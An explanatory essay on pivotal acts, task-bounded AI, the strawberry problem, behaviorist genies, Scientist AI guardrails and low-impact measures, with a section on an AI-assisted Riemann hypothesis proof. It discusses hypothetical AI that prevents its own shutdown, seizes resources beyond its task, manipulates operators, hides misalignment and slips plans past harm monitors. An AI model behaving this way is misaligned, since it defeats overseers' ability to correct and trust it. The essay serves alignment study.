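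A joker that permanently kept every ace, or superintelligence, from appearing would matter a great deal, but not necessarily for the better, because it would also rule out the red aces, the good superintelligences. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal even though the game went on. Dealing 1% more slowly would not be significant. A card that raised the probability of a red ace from 50% to 51% would not be pivotal either, although Yudkowsky called it "highly desirable".

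There is a case for giving that last card more credit. With about eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extra survival is worth 80 million lives on average, not counting future generations. Small gains also add up, since forty improvements of one point each would raise the chance from 50% to 90%. More ambitious projects can also fail. If a project has a 1% chance of achieving the change from 10% to 90%, and does no harm otherwise, it adds 0.8 points in expectation, which is less than a certain gain of one point.

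Yudkowsky argued that sorting projects this way would be unnecessary if people could put solid numbers on how much each one helps, but they can't, and without numbers they tend to overrate work they already wanted to do. This is a good reason to distrust projects whose "relevance" depends on a long chain of steps, but a weaker reason to pass over a modest measure whose effect is direct and fairly clear. The term "pivotal" is no help in choosing between such a measure and a long shot.

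### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

Yudkowsky's most detailed example of a pivotal act starts with a behaviorist genie, which barely models human minds but can build molecular machines. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them on a computer at high speed, with as little error as possible. The genie has to work out how to do this without simulating whole brains as test cases. The operators then upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal.

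In one calendar day, each researcher lives through 10,000 days:

10,000 ÷ 365.25 ≈ 27.4 years

Together the fifty uploads do about 1,370 years of work a day. If the nearest rival project is six months away from a dangerous AI, each upload has about 5,000 years to work before then. Hiring 500,000 ordinary researchers for one day would provide the same number of working days, but none of them could build on what another had found the day before. The uploads have time for a long, unhurried sequence of ideas and corrections, which Yudkowsky thought was what alignment most needed.

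The speed-up applies to thinking, however, and much less to experiments. If a test in the outside world takes a week, the researchers experience a 192-year wait for the result. They would do best at theory, and at experiments that run on computers fast enough to keep up with them. The example therefore suits someone who believes, as MIRI did, that theory is what is missing.

This act would not stop rival projects, and the researchers might still fail, so it would not by itself end the acute risk period. Yudkowsky counted it anyway because it would change the odds so much, and because the genie would be making the only uploads in the world.

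One critic doubted that AI could provide brain emulation in time, because emulation would probably need experimental evidence from real brains, which an early AGI wouldn't have. An AI that threatens everyone might well come first. Arbital's list of existential catastrophes also includes a brain scan so detailed that it reveals how the cortex works and quickly leads to an unaligned AI built on the same principles. The operators would therefore have to guard their scans extremely well, since a leak could lead to the catastrophe they were trying to avoid.

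The other candidates on Arbital are raising human intelligence well above its present maximum, at least temporarily preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising, and developing nanotechnology that leads directly to one of the other acts. Borderline cases include a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies and a widely used gene therapy that raises everyone's IQ to at least 120.

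### "Burn all GPUs" and the search for a weak act

In 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky used a blunter example: an AI that burns all GPUs, the chips on which developers train most large AI models. People often quote it as "melt all GPUs". He didn't recommend doing this. He wrote that every pivotal act he knew of was far outside what people would discuss in public, so he chose one he could honestly disown. Tiny machines that hunt down chips all over the planet would have to operate in a very complicated environment, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. The example roughly indicates how powerful an AI would need to be for a pivotal act, though he thought slightly less power would be enough. When somebody proposes an alignment method, one can ask whether it would work on an AI powerful enough to burn all GPUs.

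He set a low standard for safety. He would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal act if it had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thought that meeting even that standard was nearly all of the difficulty.

Yudkowsky then claimed that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning that no AI is both weak enough to be safe for that reason and strong enough to end the danger. He estimated that two years after the leading project can destroy the world, five others will be able to, and a weak system that does harmless things won't stop them. If people could stop them unaided with some modest act, they could do it today, so the AI has to find something that people can't. But the best methods for solving the problems we want solved also work on problems we want it to leave alone. In his example, nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue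 ones. An AI capable of a pivotal act is therefore safe only while its designers' precautions hold. Those precautions also have to work on the first serious try, because the designers can't make a thousand failed attempts at an act like burning the world's chips.

An AI that can do what people can't may not be dangerous. People fail at many things only because they are slow, expensive or few. No human staff could read every line of the world's critical software and repair the flaws, or examine the records of every large data centre for signs of a forbidden training run, but a person could understand each step of either job. An AI that did these jobs might need much less foresight than one that invents nanotechnology. Yudkowsky could reply that patched software doesn't stop a careless AI project and that inspection works only where governments already want to enforce a rule. Both replies are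 fair, but they show that such an act needs human institutions to complete it, not that it needs a dangerous AI.

Other critics objected to looking for one decisive act at all, and one of them challenged people to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years. In their analogy, engineers make a nuclear power station safe by adding many layers of protection, so that a failure in one place doesn't spread, rather than by a single heroic intervention. Firefighters may occasionally prevent a disaster, but most of the safety comes from other measures. On this view, dividing AI systems into "weak" and "strong" treats a gradual scale as a sharp break and makes measures that help a little look worthless by definition.

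Defenders of the concept answered that AGI would be unprecedented, so general lessons about complex systems hardly apply to it. They also thought that vagueness was making people too hopeful, because people with a vague plan never have to check whether its parts add up to safety. A sensible middle position is that no single measure has to be pivotal, but somebody has to explain how all the measures together would end the danger.

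A further reply is that stronger AI can protect people from weaker AI. If governments and large companies stay well ahead of everyone else, they don't need to prevent the creation of every dangerous system. They can deny it resources and expose its plans once it exists. The rejoinder is that training gets cheaper, until eventually someone can build a world-destroying AGI on a home computer, and the defenders then have to win every time. This depends on how much a weaker system can do before a stronger one notices. If it can cause irreversible harm within days, a lead in capability may not be enough. (Whether any single group has the right to carry out a pivotal act is a separate dispute.)

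### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Arbital also lists some impressive events that would not count, and one of them has since happened. It says that proving the Riemann hypothesis, like curing cancer, would be a good thing but would not resolve the alignment problem. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes where a certain function of complex numbers equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size.

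On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement. Alpöge had steered the work towards combining two very different ideas that he had seen together in a simplified setting. He said that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The method also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a much wider family of functions.

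Yudkowsky's argument is about what an AI can do that people can't, so it matters how Claude and Levent Alpöge divided the work. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about AI, argues that Claude could not have done it alone and points out that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work over several months. But Alpöge's own account credits Claude with some of the central ideas as well as the labour.

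He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop the language and its main mathematical library, published their checks the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of their members compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the library's statement of the hypothesis, and several separate checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. All the checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so any malicious code hidden in the files could not have reached them.

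This closely resembles Yudkowsky's boxed oracle. Nobody had to trust Claude's honesty or understand its reasoning to know that the theorem is true. So far, mathematicians have also received little more than the oracle's single bit. Torres (2026) observes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but don't explain the proof. Alpöge at first said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later called the figure a joke, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and the real length is about 60,000 pages.

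There are two large differences from the thought experiment. First, nobody deletes the proof, and mathematicians hope to learn a great deal from it once they have simplified it. Second, the protection covered only the result, since a proof checker keeps mathematicians from believing a false theorem but does not restrain an AI while it works.

As an act, the proof belongs where Arbital put it, because most mathematicians already assumed the hypothesis was true, rival companies are still building stronger systems, and alignment is no more solved than it was. The proof matters much more as evidence about what AI can now do. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, called the hypothesis the result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which is not weapons-grade but comes from a process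 that may soon produce something that is. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. The proof suggests that AI capable of a pivotal act is nearer than people thought.

The speed of events supports him. In August 2026 Anthropic published a related result, but Claude had been unable to resolve the hypothesis itself. A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035. But Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, suggests that the ability may not extend much beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. If so, an AI could solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding.

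The Riemann hypothesis also appears in older arguments about AI risk. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively credits the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with a scenario in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. Bostrom used a version in *Superintelligence*. An AI has now helped to prove the hypothesis without causing such a catastrophe. This doesn't refute the scenario, which was about a machine that pursues the proof regardless of the consequences and is powerful enough to rebuild planets. But it is evidence against the looser inference that any problem people have failed to solve for more than 160 years must require a system too dangerous to run. That inference was only part of the case against pivotal weak acts, but it made the case easier to believe.

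### Whether automated alignment research would qualify

If AI can do mathematics of this quality, people could also use it for alignment research. The fifty uploaded researchers were valuable only for the alignment research they would do, so an AI that did equally good work at a similar speed might be pivotal too. But uploads are people, whose goals their colleagues would more or less know, while an AI's goals are in doubt. The uploads would also be the only ones of their kind, whereas every AI company can use its own models for research, including research that makes the models stronger.

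Some invented numbers show how much this second difference matters. Suppose that, at the human pace, alignment needs five more years of work and somebody will build a dangerous AI in two. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment takes six months, but somebody builds the dangerous AI in about ten weeks. Alignment comes first only if AI speeds it up more than 2.5 times as much as it speeds up the research leading to dangerous AI. An AI that did this would change the odds drastically. One that helped every field equally would advance research in general, like the theorem-proving oracle.

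Three days after the announcement, Snider (2026) argued in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that AI may be able to automate alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to trust with the work. The usual objection is that any AI clever enough to do this research would already be too dangerous, but Snider thinks the proof is evidence against that. Superhuman research arrived before broad autonomy in the real world, which he considers lucky, and people can leave Claude to work unsupervised for weeks at a time. A system that can work through 175,000 Lean files might also be able to work through the billions of features that researchers face in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to discover what the internal parts of a neural network do. He agrees that people could still get it wrong. One reader asked how working alone on a computer for weeks differs from autonomy in the real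 world, other than not involving a robot body.

The weak point in the comparison is that mathematics has a reliable checker. Parts of alignment research can be tested in a similar way. For example, if an AI reports that part of a network stores a certain fact, researchers can alter that part and see whether the network's answers change. But no program can check whether a plan for aligning a superintelligence will work.

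Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that people can safely test a plan only on systems too weak to kill them. He expected many of the important problems, such as an AI hiding its misalignment, to appear only in stronger systems. An AI doing alignment research could therefore be mistaken or dishonest and still produce a plan that passes every available test. Developers would have to rely on its competence and honesty, which they can't establish without the research they wanted it to do. If that is right, an AI able to solve the whole alignment problem is not a weak system, and developers need much of the solution before they can trust it.

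A commenter on Snider's post raised a different doubt, about whether robust alignment is possible. The commenter agreed that recent events are excellent news if alignment is roughly as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. But robust alignment might be far harder than that, or might not exist, and a superhuman AI researcher might just tell people so. In the meantime, the same AI would greatly help anyone trying to build a stronger one. The commenter wanted to pause development and use the time to put massive resources into alignment.

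People could also keep the judgement for themselves, having the AI prove lemmas, run interpretability experiments and look for flaws in proposals, and checking its output before relying on it. This is much safer than accepting a finished plan, but it limits the speed. If checking a piece of research takes a fifth as long as doing it, even an infinitely fast AI makes the process at most five times faster. In the example above, alignment would take a year instead of five, and the dangerous AI would still arrive after ten weeks. A fivefold gain would be enough if the other projects stopped for that year. Automated research of this kind could therefore be part of a pivotal act, but the act would also have to include some way of stopping them.

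## Giving a powerful system a goal it can finish

Whatever pivotal act people choose, MIRI's plan needs a system that does its part and then stops. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Many goals that seem to meet this definition don't. Arbital's example is from Disney's *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse, as a sorcerer's apprentice, enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom keeps pouring after the cauldron is full and floods the workshop.

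### Why the broom keeps pouring

Suppose Mickey programs the broom instead of enchanting it, and wants the job done by 1 pm. He gives it this utility function:

U = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm
U = 0 otherwise

The broom's goal looks like a task because it concerns one cauldron and one deadline, and the broom can't score more than 1 however much water it carries. The flood would be easy to explain if Mickey had instead offered a point for every bucket.

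But the broom is an expected utility maximizer, so it ranks its plans by their expected score. Since the score is either 1 or 0, the expected score is just the probability that the cauldron is full:

EU(plan) = P(full | plan) × 1 + P(not full | plan) × 0 = P(full | plan)

Some invented numbers show what follows:

| Plan | Probability that the cauldron is full by 1 pm |
|---|---|
| Fill the cauldron, check it and stop | 0.99 |
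| Fill it, then add a bucket in case the camera misread the level | 0.995 |
| Keep adding buckets until 1 pm in case there is a slow leak | 0.999 |

Mickey had the first plan in mind, but the broom picks the third. The gains in probability are tiny, but pursuing them doesn't lower the score, because a flooded workshop still contains a full cauldron. A fourth plan, with a second broom standing guard, might reach 0.9995. The probability never reaches exactly 1, because the broom's camera might be faulty or its memory of filling the cauldron might be corrupt. This follows Cromwell's rule in statistics, which says that a reasoner should never be completely certain of a matter of fact, since no later evidence could then correct it. So as long as the broom has time and resources to spare, it can find a slightly better use for them.

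Soares used the same example in a talk at Google, which became MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* (2017). He compared Mickey's function with a rough version of what Mickey actually cares about, in which a flooded workshop scores −10, a death scores −1,000,000, and the result gains 0.2 if it's funny. With the flood penalty, the extra bucket in the second plan is worth carrying only if it raises the chance of a flood by less than 0.05 percentage points (0.005 ÷ 10). That might well save the workshop, but the broom would still look for ways to raise the probability of a full cauldron that don't involve a flood, such as the guard. Soares therefore treated the missing terms and the maximizing as separate faults.

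### A threshold of 0.95

The satisficer keeps the same scoring function but changes the rule for choosing a plan. If the broom accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, filling the cauldron and stopping is good enough, and a plan that scores 0.999 gets no preference. Mickey's original function already had a maximum score, but the broom kept adding effort because it compared plans by how likely they were to reach that maximum. Once it stops comparing acceptable plans, it has no reason to keep adding effort. Arbital cautiously concludes that this finally appears to be a task.

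The first of two remaining gaps is that the rule allows the modest plan but doesn't require it. Flooding the workshop also passes the threshold, so what the broom does depends on which acceptable plan its search finds first. It could even build a second machine that maximizes the chance of a full cauldron, which brings back the original problem. Mild optimization refers to designs that look for an adequate plan with modest effort and don't push any part of the work to an extreme.

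The second gap is that nothing after the 1 pm deadline affects the score, so the broom could destroy the world at 1:05 without losing a point. It would gain nothing by doing so, but a machine it left running or a slow side effect of its work might still cause that outcome. MIRI hoped to close this gap with impact penalties, which lower a plan's score according to how much the plan changes the world.

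Mickey also has to choose the threshold, the probability of success that a plan must reach. Suppose the cauldron has a crack, and the best ordinary plan has only a 0.93 chance of success. If the threshold is 0.95, the broom will look for an extraordinary plan, although Mickey would much rather it reported the crack. He can learn from experience what threshold is reasonable for filling cauldrons. The operators of a pivotal act would have no such experience, and they would be tempted to set the threshold high because so much would be at stake.

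### Every part has to finish too

A large program does many smaller jobs as part of its main one. Suppose part of the broom's software has the goal of using memory as efficiently as possible. That goal has no end, since there is usually more memory to save. If this part of the software can plan as well as the rest, it may try to acquire more computers or rewrite other programs long after the cauldron is full. Soares warned that if designers can't tell whether some subprocess is acting as a resourceful, open-ended optimizer, it may not matter how safe the top-level goal is.

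The worry applies only to parts that can plan, and ordinary memory managers are too simple to do so. In a conventional program, engineers could list the parts that can plan and give each one a limit. The parts of a neural network form during training, and nobody has a complete list of them. Giving the whole system a bounded task doesn't bound what its parts do, which is one reason MIRI insisted that developers understand their system's internal workings.

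The definition of "task AI" allows plenty of autonomy, though one Arbital reader complained that the term suggests a machine with none. The broom may choose its own route to the well and deal with a locked door by itself, as long as there is a limit to how much work is worth doing, both for the broom as a whole and for each of its parts.

### Two strawberries on a plate

Filling a cauldron doesn't take a powerful AI, so a system could pass that test and still be useless for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky wanted an equally simple task that was far beyond present technology. The AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, and then do nothing else.

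The problem seems to have grown out of simpler ones. An undated Arbital page, *identify goal concept*, discusses how to ask an AI for a strawberry without getting a plastic one that looks right on a webcam. In his 2017 talk, Soares mentioned putting a single strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects. The two-strawberry version was in circulation by February 2018, when MIRI published a transcript of Yudkowsky's conversation with the author and podcaster Sam Harris. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of research on AI with small side effects, credits a 2018 tweet by Yudkowsky.

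The strawberry task forces the AI to invent sophisticated biotechnology, but it is clearly physically possible and raises no deep moral question (Harris and Yudkowsky, 2018, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*). Yudkowsky nevertheless thought it contained at least 90% of the work of alignment, and perhaps 99%. The AI could fail in ways similar to the broom. It might build other superintelligences to help it, prevent anyone from switching it off, or surround the plate with fortresses to make it even more likely that the strawberries are there.

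Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, explains what each part of the wording tests. Copying the cells shows that the AI is powerful. Getting strawberries, and not something else, shows that people can direct it. If it then does nothing more, it either accepts correction or has an unusually good grasp of what people mean by inaction. An AI can pass some parts of this test without the others. A machine that does nothing at all passes only the last part. An AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond needs power and direction but never has to stop, so it should be easier to build, although it would kill everyone.

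Soares used chess to illustrate the difficulty of directing a powerful system. Anyone with unlimited computing power could write a program that plays perfectly by listing every possible continuation and working backwards from the wins. He didn't know how to write such a program for the strawberry task, or even for the diamond task. With the same computing power, he could write a program that strongly optimizes the future in no particular direction, and he knew how to use a powerful optimizer to prove theorems, but he didn't know how to direct one safely toward a modest goal in the physical world.

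The cauldron example also makes directing an AI look easier than it is, because Mickey writes the utility function himself. Developers instead train a neural network by gradient descent, which makes many small changes that improve its score on training examples, and they hope that the goals it ends up with match the score. Yudkowsky compared this to natural selection, which "scored" our ancestors on how many copies of their genes they left. People ended up with hundreds of smaller goals, such as eating well, and no explicit wish to spread their genes. Soares adds that people later invented condoms, which let them have sex without passing on their genes. An AI that earned high scores for completing bounded jobs might likewise acquire goals that worked well in training but have no natural end.

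The comparison with natural selection is limited because developers can see a problem coming and change the training, for example by including many cases in which the AI should stop. Soares grants that this gives them a better chance, but he is still pessimistic. He imagines a company that trains its AI not to strip-mine the landscape in the game Minecraft and to leave other games when certain characters tell it to. The training works until the AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond it, and the restraints don't extend with them. In his view, reality corrects poor reasoning in any capable system, but nothing similar corrects its goals when they depart from what people wanted. That is a good reason to distrust success in games, although Soares hardly argues for the sudden jump he expects.

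Critics have doubted that the strawberry problem is the right test. One pointed out that nearly two people die every second, and that an AI that cared about people would not stand by after delivering the strawberries. A benevolent AI would therefore fail the test, and the problem might be harder than the alignment people need for a pivotal act. This objection is right about safe AI in general, but it is less damaging to MIRI's plan, because an AI that decides for itself to go and save lives is a sovereign, and MIRI wanted to postpone building sovereigns.

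The same critic thought it unnatural for a trained mind to want only one thing. If training had given an AI the habits of thought needed to breed one puppy, those habits would probably start up again afterwards and lead it to breed another. That seems plausible, and it mostly supports Yudkowsky, since it gives a reason to expect that stopping would be hard. Another reader was puzzled by "nothing else", because the atoms for a strawberry have to come from somewhere and any computer uses energy. No plan can literally change nothing else, so somebody has to specify which changes count.

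Supporters of the plan sometimes distinguish "strawberry alignment" from the alignment an AI would need to carry out coherent extrapolated volition. One supporter thought humanity would have at least a 10% chance of flourishing if it knew how to achieve strawberry alignment. He also called it the more brittle of the two, because the AI's safety would depend on people choosing exactly the right tasks and procedures.

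### Why a general system is hard to limit

Developers could be more confident that a system would stop if it could do little else. But Yudkowsky points out in his article on limited AGI that a general AI uses the same machinery to think about cars and planes, not separate hand-built modules, so developers can't set the two abilities at different levels. He adds that an expected utility maximizer also has no separate "drive" or "emotion" to remove, though people often propose this as a way to curb an AI's ambitions. It has only predictions, a way to score outcomes, and a search for the actions that score best.

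Yudkowsky returned to the point in September 2021, in a written conversation with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. He recalled that the economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many domains. Instead, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, acquired a wide range of skills from a fairly simple design and one kind of training. People also design cars, although no region of the human brain evolved to do so. Ngo and Yudkowsky both recognised that this evidence favours shared machinery.

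In Yudkowsky's comparison, a system that drives red cars will also be able to drive blue ones. People may still be able to train it to refuse. The difference between refusal and inability matters for safety because an inability lasts until something changes, whereas a refusal has to hold every time, including when the system has a strong reason to make an exception.

Instrumental convergence works against such limits too, since more ability helps with almost any goal. A better camera, a faster processor or a second broom would each make the broom slightly more likely to fill the cauldron. A threshold doesn't remove the problem, because acquiring a faster processor can be one step in an acceptable plan. So even if developers start with a limited system, they have to make sure it doesn't remove its limits in the course of its ordinary work.

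### Leaving out human minds

Yudkowsky's most specific proposal for a limit is the behaviorist genie, a system that would understand matter very well and people very poorly. It could model other minds only in the kinds of detail its designers had approved. For example, it might be allowed to predict that a person walking towards a door is about to go through it, but not to work out what would persuade or frighten that person.

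Yudkowsky told Ngo he would draw the line there because he considered designing molecular machines lethally dangerous, but less so than writing AI code or modelling human psychology in great detail. If anyone finds an alignment method that works, he expected about 98% of it to be keeping the system from thinking about dangerous topics the job doesn't require. The other 2% would be getting it to think about the topic the job does require without coming up with a strategy that kills everyone.

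Yudkowsky considered whether an AI could be superhuman at molecular engineering but bad at understanding people, and answered, "Perhaps, but not by default." He imagined an AI that builds molecular machines the way a beaver builds dams, using specialised skills without a general ability to learn new subjects. Such an AI might be safe in some respects because it never forms a picture of the wider world. But no animal has learned to smelt iron through specialised skills alone; only humans, who are general learners, have done it. He warned that animals are a poor guide to AI, since no other animal plays chess, yet specialised computer programs do.

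Ngo suggested measuring the danger by comparing how much a system would gain during training from starting to model people with how much it would gain from becoming a better engineer. If the gain from modeling people is relatively small, training shouldn't produce much of that ability. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection never rewarded humans for building nuclear power stations. It rewarded chipping stone tools and outwitting rivals, and the ability to build power stations came with those skills. Ngo thought this depended on a peculiarity of humans, who have to relearn everything in each generation. His measure is still useful because developers could run the comparison on small systems, but a low result would not rule out an ability that arises as a by-product.

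Language models have developed in the opposite direction. They learn from text that people wrote, and working out what a writer believes and wants helps them predict what that writer will say next. A developer who wanted a behaviorist system would have to exclude most of this text from training or find a reliable way to remove what the model learned from it. The system would also be harder to instruct. One supposed advantage of a task-directed AGI is that it can ask its operators what they meant, but a system that barely understands people will be bad at noticing when it needs to ask.

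### How much agency a hard task requires

Ngo doubted that a powerful system had to be much of an agent. He used "agency" to mean, roughly, having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them for a long time. He thought that AI might come to understand the world much better than people do while having much less agency, and that such an AI could do valuable scientific work, including alignment research.

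In his view, humans are a misleading example of intelligence. Their ancestors had to survive all day in a harsh environment, in groups that rewarded seeking power. Their genes could pass on very little knowledge, so every child has to learn about the world from scratch. Nobody trains an AI for mathematics under those conditions. GPT-3 could already do various kinds of reasoning, but it lost track of what it was doing during any long task.

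Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what it takes to solve a hard problem underestimate how much different problems have in common. He said even mathematics involves goals, because a mathematician has to choose which smaller results to prove on the way to a large one. But he agreed that formal proof was a favourable case. He could imagine a machine proving something like the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, by learning a huge number of fairly shallow patterns, with a separate program directing the search.

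As the tasks moved from mathematics towards engineering, the system needed more of the abilities that worried Yudkowsky. A proof needn't refer to anything on Earth, and a computer can check it. An AI that studies data from a particle collider has to form hypotheses about the real world, but if it neither built nor ran the collider, it doesn't have to influence anything. An AI that designs experiments has to plan, choosing actions for their consequences. Yudkowsky accepted that analysing existing data was significantly safer than active science, but he couldn't think of a pivotal act that required only data analysis.

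Ngo thought that a system could have a limited ability to plan effects in the world, and that the choice of training data could keep it from acquiring more. Yudkowsky thought the amount of this ability mattered less than the underlying machinery. He said that asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is not very different from asking them for a hundred million, because either way they would first have to invent all the technology. If this is right, giving a system a small task doesn't keep its abilities small, but it still limits what the system has a reason to do with them.

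Ngo also suggested limiting the length of the experiments an AI trains on. An AI trained only on experiments lasting a few hours or days might understand the results extremely well but forget what it was doing if it ran for a month. Yudkowsky considered such restrictions obvious precautions but didn't expect them to be enough. He recalled a language model that had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then coped with about 4,000. Later events have weakened the idea that poor concentration would protect people by default. By November 2026, people could leave Claude to work unsupervised for weeks. Because long jobs are valuable, developers have a strong reason to train AIs for them, and a project that wanted a forgetful AI would have to preserve that limitation deliberately.

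### A planner for imaginary situations

In his second session with Yudkowsky, Ngo described a system that receives an imaginary situation and a goal and writes a plan that would work there. It has to reason about consequences, but it isn't trying to achieve anything in its actual situation. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a system would be noticeably less dangerous. But if someone describes the real world to it as the imaginary situation, the same system, unchanged, plans for the real world. Soares, the moderator, pointed out that writing a plan is still different from carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed but said a single extra command would remove the difference.

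Soares then argued that the plan itself could be dangerous, whatever produced it. A plan for starting a company that makes its owner rich almost every time anyone follows it must include ways of dealing with competitors, accidents and bad luck, so that it returns to its target after every setback. It also can't work against itself. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples and then trades the apples for four oranges wastes an orange. The more of this waste a plan avoids, the more it resembles the work of someone with a single consistent aim, and nothing guarantees that it's the aim people wanted. A useful plan would have to correct for every obstacle except its own operators when they try to stop it. That exception is a strange thing to ask for, and it is a separate problem.

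He suspected that Ngo might accept all of this and still deny that saving the world takes a laser. On that view, looser plans, like those a language model writes, might be enough if people filled in the gaps. Soares expected such plans to fall far short, but admitted that GPT-3 had already surprised him.

People can carry out a written plan one step at a time and stop when something looks wrong, an advantage that Yudkowsky passed over quickly. How much this helps depends on whether they can understand the steps. Ngo asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky said that a system designing molecular machines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. The share would have to be so small that the system never finished working out how. This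 standard seems too strict for a plan that people can check line by line, but it is about right for a design that nobody else understands.

### The first system that can do the job

Ngo made his question more precise in a later online discussion of "pervasive consequentialism", roughly the idea that planning for results is part of everything a capable mind does. He asked how agentic the first AI able to do a given task will be. A brilliant, highly agentic AI would be dangerous with almost any task, so pointing out that it would be dangerous with this one doesn't help answer the question.

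He illustrated this with the Riemann hypothesis. Humans took over the planet long before anyone had proved it, because evolution made them better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. Training might suit an AI to science instead, so that it makes great discoveries while it is still comparatively bad at seizing power. Ngo expected this to stop being reassuring eventually, since a sufficiently capable system could seize power easily even if that was what it did worst, but he was asking only about the first system able to do a pivotal task. Another participant objected that people might have proved the hypothesis much earlier if they had made it a main goal, so the order of events reflects interest as well as ability.

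So far, AI has developed in the order Ngo hoped for. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof by computer, and no AI has taken over the world. This is only weak evidence that the first system to do a pivotal task will be barely agentic, because Claude is a general model that can also work for weeks on its own. Yudkowsky had also allowed in 2021 that mathematics might be an exception. A better test of their disagreement would be an AI that designs a working molecular machine but is bad at pursuing its own goals over long periods.

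### An AI that only explains and predicts

Other researchers have proposed deliberately building a non-agentic system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues call their design Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that would explain the available data and gives each a probability. Its inference machine then answers questions by taking all the plausible theories into account.

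Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks whether a drug is safe. One theory has a probability of 70% and implies a 99% chance that the drug is safe. Another has a probability of 30% and implies a 60% chance. The system answers:

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.87

A system that adopted the more likely theory would have answered 0.99. The weighted answer shows the remaining doubt, and the Scientist AI is supposed to have no goal that would give it a reason to prefer one answer over another. Bengio and colleagues want to use it for research and as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the agent may proceed only if the estimate is low enough.

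This is close to what Ngo had in mind, and it is a safer starting point than his planner because it produces estimates rather than plans. People could still build a planner around it by generating a thousand plans, asking how likely each one is to succeed, and carrying out the one with the best chance. That procedure is an expected utility maximizer with the same fault as the broom, even though no single part of it has a goal.

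The guardrail would remove many of the bad plans. If 200 of the thousand are dangerous and the harm estimate misses 1% of those, two get through. The system may well choose one of them, because ruthless plans are often effective. Operators could reduce this risk by satisficing, which means taking the first plan that passes both tests instead of the one most likely to succeed. They would still need to tell the system what counts as harm.

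## Why low impact became a requirement

A sovereign with correct values would already know what counts as harm. It would see that a slightly fuller cauldron isn't worth a flooded workshop, and it would make a very large change, such as ending malaria, if that change was worth making. A general preference for changing as little as possible would only hinder it. Naiff and Goel point out that a complete description of what people value would already give bad side effects low scores, so anyone who had one would probably not have to solve side effects separately.

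MIRI's limited system has to work without those values. This spares its designers the hardest part of the job, but it also removes what would have kept the system from using unacceptable means. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that an AI could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or cure a woman's cancer by killing her. Something else has to rule such plans out. The proposed substitute was low impact, meaning that the system should complete its task while changing as little else as possible.

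Operators could instead examine every plan, or the system could learn to predict their objections, as Christiano wanted. A penalty on large effects adds some protection against disasters that nobody has thought of, because almost any way of killing everyone also changes a great deal else. The post *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* suggests using such a penalty to limit the influence of early task AIs. It also suggests one as insurance against mistakes in a system's description of what people value, so even a sovereign whose values were only approximately right might need some caution about large changes.

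### Why "big" might be easier to specify than "bad"

A list of forbidden effects leaves out whatever its writers forgot, and Armstrong and Levinstein observe that it also has to grow as the AI becomes more powerful. For example, a household robot might have a list of everything it must not damage. The list mentions vases and windows but not the ozone layer, because nobody expects a household robot to harm it. If a later version learns to invent chemicals, nothing on the list stops it from releasing one that damages the ozone layer. Tests of the earlier version would not have revealed the gap, because that version would have behaved perfectly.

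Yudkowsky hoped that a rule against large effects would survive such a change. What counts as bad depends on everything people care about, but "big" might have a simple core that designers could write down, or at least teach with a manageable number of examples.

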